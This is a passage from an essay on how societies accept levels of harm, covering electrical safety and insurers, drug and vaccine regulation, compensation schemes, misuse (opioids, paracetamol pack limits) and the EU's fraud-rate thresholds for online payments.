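Electric light frightened the public and insurers for different reasons. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the wires above a crowded Manhattan street, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous overhead lines. Insurers worried more about wiring that set buildings on fire.

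Insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, which had miles of new wiring. They hired William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect it. The following year two insurers' associations paid him to open a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1895 his team of three ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. Manufacturers soon paid for the inspections because buyers trusted the laboratory's label. According to Crawford and Goh, the laboratory issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month in 1923.

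Insurers also started what is now the National Electrical Code. The National Board called electrical inspectors together in 1892 and published a code in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, which grew out of an insurers' meeting about sprinkler rules, now revises it every three years. The code becomes law only where a state or city adopts it. It specifies wires, fuses and sockets in detail but sets no target for deaths.

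For a long time the code's main devices protected property better than people. A fuse cuts the power when the current is large enough to overheat the wires, typically 15 or 20 amperes in an American home. A person with wet hands may have a resistance of about 1,000 ohms, so touching a live 120-volt wire would send about 0.12 amperes through the body. That can be fatal, but it is less than a hundredth of the current needed to blow a 15-ampere fuse.

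Earthing, which Americans call grounding, connects the metal case of an appliance to the ground through a good conductor. If a live wire comes loose and touches the case, a very large current flows and blows the fuse. Earthing does little for a person who touches the live wire directly.

A ground-fault circuit interrupter, also called a residual-current device, compares the current flowing out to an appliance with that flowing back. If they differ by about 0.005 amperes, some current is taking another path, perhaps through a person, and the device cuts the power in a fraction of a second. The person may still get a painful shock. Like the collapsing steering column, the device protects careless users as well as careful ones.

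### Electrocutions before and after ground-fault protection

The code first required this protection for outdoor sockets in 1971, then for bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978 and kitchens in 1987, and later for other places. Few homes had it in the 1970s, so that decade is a reasonable baseline. The rates below use the average population in each period.

| Period | Electrocutions per year | Per million people | Source |
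|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | 1,101 | 5.1 | ESFI |
| 2002–04 | 399 | 1.4 | Hnatov |
| 2011–20 | 275 | 0.9 | Hanway and colleagues |

The electrocution rate fell by about 83 percent. The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), a non-profit, attributes essentially all of the decline to ground fault circuit interrupters. ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* estimates that without them electrocutions would be 603 percent higher, or about 1,750 a year, which is roughly the number the 1970s rate would produce in today's population.

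That is too generous, because many electrocutions involve power lines or industrial equipment, which a device in a bathroom cannot affect. ESFI's own figures show that electrocutions not involving consumer products fell by two-thirds, from about 610 a year in the 1970s to about 208 a year in 2011 to 2023, probably because of safer working practices and better equipment.

ESFI also reports a 93 percent drop in electrocutions from consumer products between 1975 and 2020, but officials changed how they counted these deaths during that period. *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hnatov 2009) explains that analysts used to assume many deaths at home or on farms involved consumer products, and later checked nearly every death certificate. The change cut the estimate for 2002 from 180 to 60. Under the old rule, deaths fell from 491 a year in the 1970s to 180 in 2001, a drop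 of 63 percent. That is still a large drop, and the way the device works gives good reason to think it caused a substantial share of it.

The improvement has since stalled. Hanway, Massie and Seebruck (2023) estimate in *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* that there were about 100 such deaths a year from 2018 to 2020, up from about 60 in most earlier years of the decade. One reason is a hobby called fractal wood burning, in which people use high voltage, often from a dismantled microwave oven, to burn patterns into wood. A ground-fault device generally cannot detect a shock from the high-voltage side of the oven's transformer.

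Another reason is that the code mostly applies to new wiring, so owners of older homes can go without the devices. ESFI says perhaps 43 million homes still lack them. It also cites an official estimate that proper protection could prevent 47 percent of today's electrocutions. That would be about 117 deaths a year, more than the 90 that Hanway and colleagues attribute to all consumer products in 2020, so the estimate is probably too high unless it includes many deaths from household wiring.

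Electrical fires killed more people than shocks did, as the insurers had feared. CPSC's *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, issued around 1990, reported about 900 deaths a year in electrical home fires and about 300 electrocutions in or around the home. Ranges and ovens were involved in more of the fires than household wiring was.

### Insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, and the history of fire and electricity is the best evidence for this. Good regulation needs information about what people do, what precautions cost and how much harm they prevent, and insurers collect it in the course of business. In a shorter version that the Cato Institute published, the two add that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses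 money if it misjudges a risk and can undercut its rivals if it finds a cheap precaution. The law could then set simple rules about who is liable and leave insurers to work out the details.

Critics in insurance law accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but doubt that they make the world much safer than it would be without insurance. An insurer can protect itself from a bad risk by charging more, capping the payout or refusing cover, all of which are cheaper than teaching customers to be careful. If it pays for research into safer buildings, its competitors benefit as well. Customers may also switch companies before a precaution has paid off. Over the long run, insurers that pass their costs on to customers have no strong reason to mind high losses, as long as they can predict them.

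The factory mutuals fit Ben-Shahar and Logue's account very well because they had large customers worth inspecting, members who kept the savings, and precautions an inspector could check. The ordinary insurers of the 1860s fit the critics' account, since they competed on price and did little about fire until it ruined them. When insurers funded shared research, they usually did it through an association, which keeps competitors from getting the benefit for free.

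Crawford and Goh give a recent case that supports both sides. An insurer-funded institute developed a standard for storm-resistant houses, and after one hurricane in Alabama, houses built to it had at least 55 percent fewer claims. Yet Alabama requires insurers to give coastal owners a discount for meeting the standard, which would be unnecessary if competition reliably rewarded precautions.

### The test of compulsory motor insurance

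Motor insurance ought to be a good case for insurers as regulators. Massachusetts made liability cover compulsory in 1927, and nearly every state now requires it, so insurers have some say over who may drive. A young driver with a drunk-driving conviction may face a premium high enough to keep him off the road. Insurers have millions of crash records, and crashes are close to independent, with barely more than one death in each fatal crash. Insurers can also see a driver's age, car and past crashes, although until recently they could not see speeding or seat belt use. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) includes motor insurers in its study of the tools liability insurers use against moral hazard.

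But the law requires insurers to cover only a small part of the harm. In California, the minimum coverage for the injury or death of one person has been $30,000 since 2025. The EPA's value of a statistical life is about 390 times as much.

At the 2025 death rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 7,600 chance of being involved in a death, counting each death once. That is an expected loss of about $1,540 a year at the EPA's value of a statistical life, but it costs the insurer at most about $4 a year under a policy with California's minimum liability coverage. Injuries and damaged cars add much more to the premium, and many drivers buy extra cover. Even so, the price of a basic policy gives a driver almost no reason to avoid killing someone, beyond the reasons to avoid any crash.

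Countries that require motor insurance can still have very different rates of road deaths. Sweden, Britain and nearly all American states require it, yet Americans die on the roads at nearly three times the Swedish rate per mile, and Britain's death rate is less than half the American one. British law also requires unlimited cover for injuries to other people. The larger payouts might encourage British insurers to be stricter, but Britain also has different roads, speeds and vehicles, so its lower death rate doesn't prove that they do.

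American motor insurers have probably saved more lives by influencing government than by setting premiums. In 1959 three associations covering 80 percent of the market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its tests in 1969 led to the first federal bumper standards, which mainly reduce repair bills. In 1976 its crash films helped show Congress that airbags worked. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that officials had not justified dropping it. State Farm did this even though insurers could have passed on the cost of deaths. But insurers succeeded through regulation, which Ben-Shahar and Logue hoped insurance could partly replace.

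### Profitable level or public choice

Insurers came close to choosing the level of fire loss in the New England mills. They knew what losses to expect in each class, and they demanded precautions until those losses fitted the premium. The level they set was for property loss, and workers became safer where the same sprinklers protected both them and the property.

Outside the mills, no single group decided what rate of harm to accept. The current rates of about 13 fire deaths and 0.8 electrocutions per million people a year result from insurers' codes, city rules on exits, manufacturers' designs, and whether millions of households replaced their smoke alarm batteries.

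A public decision about home sprinklers can partly set the rate of fire deaths a society tolerates, even if no one states a number. The National Safety Council's figures imply about 2,900 deaths in home fires in 2024. Across roughly 146 million homes, that is about 1 death per 50,000 homes a year. At the EPA's value of a statistical life, preventing all of these deaths would be worth about $235 per home a year. If a sprinkler system cost $6,000 and lasted 30 years, it would cost $200 a year and would have to prevent about 85 percent of these deaths to pay for itself on lives saved alone. Counting the damage and injuries it prevents would strengthen the case for sprinklers, while counting maintenance and interest would weaken it.

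Home insurers have little reason to push for sprinklers, because a home policy doesn't pay for the owner's death. The model code for houses has included a sprinkler requirement for new one- and two-family homes since its 2009 edition. California and Maryland require sprinklers, but most states removed that requirement when they adopted the code. By choosing not to impose the cost on home buyers, legislators and code officials in those states accepted deaths that sprinklers would have prevented.

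## Side effects accepted for a patient's benefit

State officials decided the sprinkler question for all future home buyers. With medicines, officials decide only whether a company may sell a drug, and a doctor and patient then decide whether that patient should take it. Because the person who bears a drug's risks is usually the one it may help, a regulator can reasonably approve a dangerous drug for a disabling disease and reject a much safer one for headaches. Regulators compare each drug's benefits with its risks, a comparison they call the benefit–risk balance, so medicine has no single tolerable rate of harm.

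### What changed after thalidomide

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. The thalidomide disaster showed how little that might protect people. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from the 1950s. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) reports that the company's leaflets also recommended it for complaints ranging from irritability to tuberculosis, and for pregnant women. The drug reached more than 46 countries. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects.

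Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market because she thought the safety evidence was inadequate. News reports about her in 1962 helped an existing drug bill through Congress, which passed it unanimously. The new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required FDA approval before any sale and made companies pass on reports of adverse reactions. The main new requirement was that companies prove a drug worked. The FDA explains this response to a safety disaster by saying that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, since even a mild side effect is unacceptable in a drug that does nothing.

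Companies now test a drug in three phases before approval. In phase 1, they usually give it to 20 to 100 healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand. FDA reviewers then record their judgement of the disease, the treatments already available, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how doctors could manage them, without using a formula to combine these into a score.

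### Why rare reactions appear after sale

European leaflets sort side effects into five classes by frequency. The last column applies the rule of three to each class.

| Class on the leaflet | Patients affected | Patients needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | Up to 30 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Up to 300 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Up to 3,000 |
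| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Up to 30,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | More than 30,000 |

The classes describe only how often a reaction occurs, so a regulator may accept a "common" reaction to one drug and refuse a "very rare" one to another. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients will probably show the uncommon reactions and miss many of the rare ones. If people also get the condition without the drug, seeing a case may not show that the drug caused it.

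That happened with RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself and becomes blocked, against one of 4,633 infants on a placebo. The rate was more than twice as high with a vaccine, but if the vaccines had no effect, six cases would still split at least that unevenly by chance about two times in five. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, investigators looked for a link and found none, so the maker, Wyeth, listed the condition on the leaflet as a possible side effect and officials asked doctors to report cases.

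By July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a national database that relies mostly on voluntary reports. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculated that 14 to 16 infants would develop the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence alone, and only 11 of the reported cases clearly belonged in that comparison. The reports alone therefore did not show that the vaccine raised the risk. But CDC suspected that doctors had left many cases unreported, and early evidence from elsewhere also suggested a higher risk. At a large Californian health plan, infants vaccinated in the previous week had 5.7 times the risk of unvaccinated infants, though that figure rested on a single case. Minnesota found a similar rate among recently vaccinated infants,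 based on three cases.

CDC asked doctors to stop giving the vaccine anyway. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm while larger studies ran. Those studies showed that the risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports that by the time of the workshop it summarises, experts had settled on about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. In October 1999 CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine.

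### Was one in 10,000 too many?

On the numbers alone, RotaShield did more good than harm. Rotavirus put about 130 in every 10,000 American children in hospital. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the vaccine gave 70 to 90 percent protection against moderate to severe diarrhoea. If that held for hospital stays, vaccinating 10,000 infants would have prevented roughly 90 to 120 of them and caused one bowel obstruction. The vaccine would also have prevented more deaths than it caused. Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million infants born each year would have caused about 400 obstructions, and at the 0.3 percent death rate usual in rich countries, about one of those infants would have died.

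CDC gave two reasons for dropping the vaccine: intussusception is serious, and people believed that oral rehydration (giving a child water with sugar and salts) could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. So officials compared the vaccine with another treatment rather than with no treatment. That is the right comparison if parents use oral rehydration, but Peter and Myers report that American use of it was relatively low.

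At the workshop, David Salisbury of the British health department asked what risk of intussusception the United States would have tolerated to keep vaccinating. Peter and Myers record no answer, and later decisions provide only a rough one. Researchers tested a replacement vaccine in about 68,000 infants and found 12 cases of intussusception among the vaccinated and 15 among the rest. After launch, studies of the two new vaccines in several countries detected one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, and health authorities did not change their recommendations. The top of that range is not far below the lowest estimate for RotaShield, about eight per 100,000.

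The later authorities had a better case because they could show the balance of benefits and harms for their own populations. *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015* (Lamrani, Tubert-Bitter and colleagues, 2017) estimated that vaccination there prevented about 1,074 hospital stays a year and caused five. The infants in all these cases could not consent, so their parents accepted the risk for them, mostly on the advice of officials who had weighed it against the benefits.

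### A brain infection that patients accepted

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data. The drug cut relapses by about 68 percent compared with a placebo, far more than the drugs then on sale. Three months after the approval, its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because patients in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables.

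Investigators re-examined about 3,000 trial patients and confirmed three cases, two of them fatal. That put the risk at 1 in 1,000 (plausible range 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000) for patients who had taken the drug for an average of 18 months. A senior FDA official recalls in Temple (2014), *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, that the rate was the main worry. The infections had appeared after more than two years of treatment, and few people had taken the drug that long, so nobody knew whether the risk would rise.

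The agency put the question to an advisory panel in March 2006. The agency's staff had written that it was "unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable." Patients and relatives were less doubtful. Christy Cooksey-Dressell told the panel that her mother had put aside her walker after one dose and was now getting worse again. "We're willing to take that 1-in-1,000 risk," she said, as the *Sun Journal* reported. The panel voted 12 to 0 to bring the drug back. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Biogen Drug* (2006) quotes the panel's chairman, the neurologist Karl Kieburtz, saying it was "likely we are going to see deaths" but that doctors and patients could find a reasonable balance.

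The FDA let the drug return while acknowledging that it would kill some of its users. The evidence for the rate was three cases.

The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) lists the conditions for the drug's return. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle it, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Patients had a brain scan before starting treatment and check-ups after three months, six months and then every six months. They could not combine the drug with others that weaken the immune system. The FDA generally reserved it for people whom other treatments had failed, although the panel had voted 7 to 5 against that restriction.

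The risk did climb, and by September 2013 there were 401 cases. In *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025) cite Biogen's figure of 3.43 cases per 1,000 patients as of February 2024, more than three times the estimate the panel had heard and above the top of its range. They also report that 70 percent or more of patients with the disease survive, which suggests about one death per 1,000 people treated. Even spread over five years of treatment, that is about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the highest risk that HSE would tolerate for someone living near a chemical plant. Unlike the plant's neighbour, who gets little in return for the risk, the patient may keep the ability to walk.

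A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which causes the infection, has since made the average rate much less important. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) estimated at most 0.09 cases per 1,000 among patients without the antibodies. Among patients who had the antibodies, had taken immune-suppressing drugs before natalizumab and had been on natalizumab for more than two years, the rate was about 11 per 1,000, more than a hundred times as high.

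Newer drugs are also available now, and Glenn and colleagues say they control the disease about as well, with a risk of PML that is orders of magnitude lower. For a patient whose blood test indicates a higher risk of PML, a drug that was worth the risk in 2006 may not be now.

### Thalidomide under lock and key

Thalidomide also returned to use. Brazil approved it in 1965 for a painful complication of leprosy, and the FDA did the same in 1998. Doctors now also use it to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its benefits and risks are harder to weigh because the worst harm falls on a fetus, which gains nothing from the treatment. According to the American label, a single dose can cause severe birth defects, and about 40 percent of affected infants reportedly die at or soon after birth.

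Regulators therefore try to prevent every pregnancy exposed to thalidomide rather than set an acceptable number. In the United States, a woman who could conceive has to use two forms of contraception, starting a month before treatment, and complete a survey and have a negative pregnancy test before getting a prescription. Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* enrolled 26,655 patients in its original survey and received no reports of pregnancy. Only 6 percent, about 1,600, were women who could conceive, so the result is consistent with a true pregnancy rate among them as high as 1 in 530.

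Brazil had a much worse record with thalidomide. *Teratogens*, a review of drugs that cause birth defects, cites 34 South American cases from the 1960s to the 1990s, 33 of them in Brazil, mostly among children of mothers with leprosy. For most of that time Brazil had no detailed controls on the drug. Its controls are now strict, but de Jesus and colleagues found that the health ministry had still not built the national patient register the rules require, and that some health centres had dispensed thalidomide without accreditation. Brazil also has far more leprosy than the United States, so more women there need the drug.

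### How long withdrawals take

A regulator that learns of a new reaction can add it to the leaflet, require a prominent warning, write to doctors, restrict who may supply the drug, or end its sale. Withdrawal tends to come late. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Half stayed on sale for 18 years or more before any country withdrew them, and the median gap between the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time on sale was ten years and the median gap was three.

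The trend toward faster withdrawal is partly an artefact, because a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the study only if some country withdrew it within eight years, while a drug launched in 1960 had half a century to be withdrawn.

Deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal. In an earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson examined 95 medicines that at least one country withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 percent were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 47 percent took more than two years, and the delay did not shrink over six decades. At least 16 of the 95 were still on sale somewhere.

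Some of this delay is defensible. One death in a sick patient rarely shows that the drug was responsible, and a drug that occasionally kills may still be the best treatment available. Case reports on individual patients were the best evidence behind 71 percent of the 462 withdrawals, so regulators often had to decide with very little evidence. But the evidence can't have been the only influence, because countries reached very different conclusions. Of the 462 drugs, 179 came off the market in only one country, and just 43 did so worldwide.

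Incomplete reporting makes the problem worse. Peter and Myers cite an estimate that the national database received 47 percent of the intussusception cases after RotaShield, even though the leaflet listed the reaction and officials had asked doctors to watch for it. Regulators reply that voluntary reports are meant to raise an alarm for others to investigate. That worked with RotaShield. The database held too few cases to prove anything, but within months CDC had measured the risk from hospital and health-plan records.

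### Who holds the evidence

Companies run most trials of their own drugs and collect many of the reports that follow. Biogen and Elan funded the study that put natalizumab's risk at 1 in 1,000 and managed the patient monitoring programme, and the 2024 figure is Biogen's own. The company's numbers rose over time, which one would not expect if it were hiding cases. Other companies have hidden cases. Onakpoya and colleagues describe eight deaths linked to the drug dithiazanine iodide, of which only two reached the medical literature and the other six were in a company brochure.

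Regulators can answer that they see far more than journals publish. American law has required companies to report adverse reactions since 1962, and to register most trials of approved drugs and post the results publicly since 2007. These rules make concealment riskier, but companies still decide what to study in their trials, and have little reason to pay for a large study of a danger nobody has noticed.

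### The harm of delay

People can often identify a patient whom a drug injured, but usually not one who died waiting for a drug. Critics argue that officials therefore fear a bad approval more than a slow one. Kelsey received a presidential medal for holding thalidomide back. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and he argued that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Defenders of the law replied that the number had begun to fall earlier, and that many of the older drugs did little good.

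RotaShield is a stronger example for the critics. When Wyeth withdrew it, rotavirus was killing about 450,000 children a year worldwide, and the United States did not license a replacement until 2006. If poor countries had used RotaShield and it had prevented only 1 in 100 of those deaths for six years, about 27,000 children would have lived. The CDC describes its primary goal as protecting the American public, so it did not have to consider those children in its decision. Other governments did not have to follow the CDC, but a health minister would have struggled to defend giving children a vaccine that Americans had rejected.

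The FDA has tried to get some drugs to patients sooner by approving them early and requiring more data afterwards. Early approval can miss side effects that take longer to appear. The FDA approved natalizumab on one year of results, and the first two reported cases of PML, a serious brain infection, were in patients who had taken the drug for 28 and 36 months.

The agency has also lifted restrictions that it thinks patients no longer need. In 2025 it ended the special distribution rules for a class of drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs, after analysing two decades of data on pregnancies, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Removes REMS Requirements for Embryofetal Toxicity Risk*. It did the same for CAR-T therapies, which re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) attributes this to doctors'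 experience in managing the dangerous reactions. The agency added that reports of those reactions had stayed consistent, which is weaker evidence because the restrictions were in force at the time. In February 2026 it approved lighter rules for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. It has kept the controls on thalidomide and its two close relatives, and in 2026 it aligned the three programmes.

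### Paying for a harm accepted in advance

If officials recommend a vaccine knowing that it will injure a few children, those children have a strong claim on everyone else, even though nobody did anything wrong. Ordinary lawsuits serve them badly because courts usually require proof of a defect or a failure to warn. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the business. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault scheme. Families apply to a special federal court and don't have to show that anyone was careless.

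The scheme has a table of injuries and time limits. If a child develops intussusception within 21 days of a first or second dose of rotavirus vaccine, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause, though the government can still argue for another. In 2000 Congress extended the scheme to injuries that required a hospital stay and surgery. At least eight of the first 15 reported RotaShield cases had required both. Families whose child's injury is not in the table have to prove the cause themselves, which is much harder.

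A tax on each vaccine dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the awards. For a rotavirus vaccine given in three doses, the tax raises $225,000 from every 100,000 infants. With one to six extra cases per 100,000, that is $37,500 to $225,000 per case. The tax works like an insurance premium, collected on every vaccinated child to cover the expected harm. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, but its payment for a death has stayed at $250,000 since 1986, about one forty-seventh of the EPA's value of a statistical life.

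In return, manufacturers gained protection from most lawsuits, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that families cannot sue over a vaccine's design. That removes one reason to develop a safer version, but regulators and buyers provide others. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield even though the scheme protected it from most claims.

Sweden and Japan run comparable schemes for medicines in general, but in the United States people injured by an ordinary drug still have to sue. Thalidomide survivors also had to sue in several countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* notes that no prosecution of Grünenthal succeeded, and that the company apologised only in 2012, without admitting liability.

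## Deliberate misuse

America's vaccine scheme pays families whose children were injured by a recommended vaccine. Some of the harm from older technologies comes instead from people who meant to cause it or who ignored a clear warning, and societies have mostly argued about who should be held responsible for that harm.

Some harms fall between a plain accident, such as a burst tyre, and a deliberate attack, such as driving a car at someone. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message carelessly took a risk but did not want the result. Misuse is foreseeable if the maker could have predicted it, whatever the user intended. Car makers know that some buyers will speed or drive drunk, and courts in many American states expect manufacturers to allow for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen.

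### Arson, drunk driving and attacks with vehicles

Arson is a clear case of misuse, and the law blames the person who lit the fire, not the company that made the matches. But insurance can give owners a motive for arson. In the 1970s some landlords in the Bronx and other poor city districts had their own buildings burned to collect on policies worth more than the buildings. States responded by protecting insurers from lawsuits for reporting suspicious claims to investigators.

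Drunk drivers rarely intend to hurt anyone, but they knowingly put other people at risk. Responsibility no longer falls only on the driver. In most states, victims can sue a bar that served someone who was obviously drunk. In 2021 Congress directed NHTSA to require car makers to equip new cars with technology that detects impaired drivers, but NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline.

In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. Road accidents in mainland France killed about 40 times as many that year. Police shot the driver dead, and a court later convicted eight other people in connection with the attack, but hardly anyone blamed the lorry's manufacturer. Cities put up barriers around crowded streets. Automatic brakes, a precaution against accidents, also helped when another attacker drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market five months later.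 According to German press reports on the investigation, they stopped the lorry after 70 to 80 metres.

### Opioids outside the pharmacy

Diversion is the movement of a prescription drug from the legal supply to people it was not prescribed for. American officials at first blamed patients who faked pain, doctors who sold prescriptions, and dealers. As with cars, manufacturers were later blamed too. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a strong slow-release painkiller, in 1996. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Three large drug distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson later agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle claims over their part in the opioid epidemic.

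Nearly every US state has built a database that lets doctors see whether a patient already gets opioids from another prescriber. The Drug Enforcement Administration caps how much of each opioid companies may make in a year. Since 2018, the law has required it to estimate how much of five of these opioids is diverted to misuse and to lower the caps accordingly. Nobody treats this official estimate as a tolerable level of misuse, and the agency can count only the diversion that somebody noticed.

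In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but American heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths rose most in states where more people had misused OxyContin before the change. They attributed a substantial share of the increase to the new version, a harm that data on OxyContin misuse alone would have missed.

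### Smaller packs of paracetamol

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a safe painkiller at the recommended dose, but an overdose can destroy the liver. In September 1998 the British government limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. It put the duty on manufacturers and retailers rather than on people who harm themselves. The reasoning is that a crisis often passes, and a person with fewer tablets in the house is likely to come to less harm in the meantime. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* cites interviews in which most patients had thought about the overdose only briefly, and many had used tablets they already had.

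Deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell 27 percent, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the law to 154 a year in the six years after it. Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the fall. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, confirmed that the death rate dropped sharply when the limits came in, but found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in much the same way. They concluded that the law might have coincided with a wider decline in fatal poisonings.

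The aspirin comparison is weak because the 1998 law also limited aspirin packs, and aspirin was involved in only 457 deaths in twelve years. Antidepressants are a more serious objection because the limits did not apply to them. In *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) thought it understandable if readers were puzzled that such a large drop counted as little evidence.

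A longer evaluation supports the law. *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation* followed deaths for just over eleven years and estimated 17 fewer every three months than expected from earlier trends. That is a total of 765 fewer deaths, a 43 percent reduction, or 990 fewer if accidental poisonings are included. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the fall in other poisonings and in suicide generally. One analysis found that registrations for liver transplants fell by 61 percent, but a more cautious one found no clear fall. The number of transplants performed did not clearly fall either.

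Other evidence is mixed. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that researchers did not see the same benefits in Scotland under the same limits. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11 to 31 percent in five of six studies, but results for deaths were less consistent. The law probably saved several hundred lives, though the number is uncertain.

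In 2001 Ireland set lower limits on paracetamol packs than Britain's, at 12 tablets in shops and 24 in pharmacies, and Australia tightened its own limits in February 2025. Britain could copy Ireland or put paracetamol behind the pharmacy counter. By choosing a pack size, British ministers have accepted some number of overdose deaths, which the law does not state, in exchange for convenience for millions of people with headaches.

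### A fraud rate written into law

European payment law normally requires a bank or other payment provider to carry out strong customer authentication when someone pays online. This means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a provider may skip this check on smaller payments if its fraud rate is no higher than a set figure.

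| Payments of up to | Highest fraud rate allowed for remote card payments | Fraud per €1 million of payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €1,300 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €600 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €100 |

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation, defines a provider's fraud rate as the value of its fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. The provider must also screen each payment as it happens and apply the full check if anything looks abnormal, such as unusual spending. If its rate stays above the limit for a given payment size for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for payments of that size.

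The European Banking Authority left this exemption out of its first draft of the rules and added it in 2017, after a consultation that drew 224 responses. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still listed the regulation in August 2026, although EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on a new payments law in November 2025.

The regulation's percentages set how low a provider's fraud rate must be before it may relax a safeguard, not how much fraud Europe should tolerate. A provider with a rate of 0.5 percent cannot use the exemption, but it does not break this rule.

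Officials can answer that question with a number because the harm is financial, so they don't have to put a price on a life. Suppose a shop earns €20 on a €100 sale, and 1 customer in 100 abandons the purchase when asked for an identity check. The check costs the shop €0.20 per sale on average. At a fraud rate of 0.13 percent, it can prevent at most €0.13 of fraud per sale, so skipping it makes sense.

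Unlike the harm from a poisoning or a lorry attack, losses from payment fraud can also be refunded, measured and capped. EU law generally requires the provider to refund a customer for a fraudulent payment it let through without strong authentication, so the company that gains from the easier sale also bears the loss. Customers notice most missing money within weeks, so the count of fraudulent payments is fairly reliable, and with millions of payments even a rate of 0.01 percent is measurable. The cap on each payment limits the loss from any single mistake.

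### Why last year's misuse rate is a poor guide

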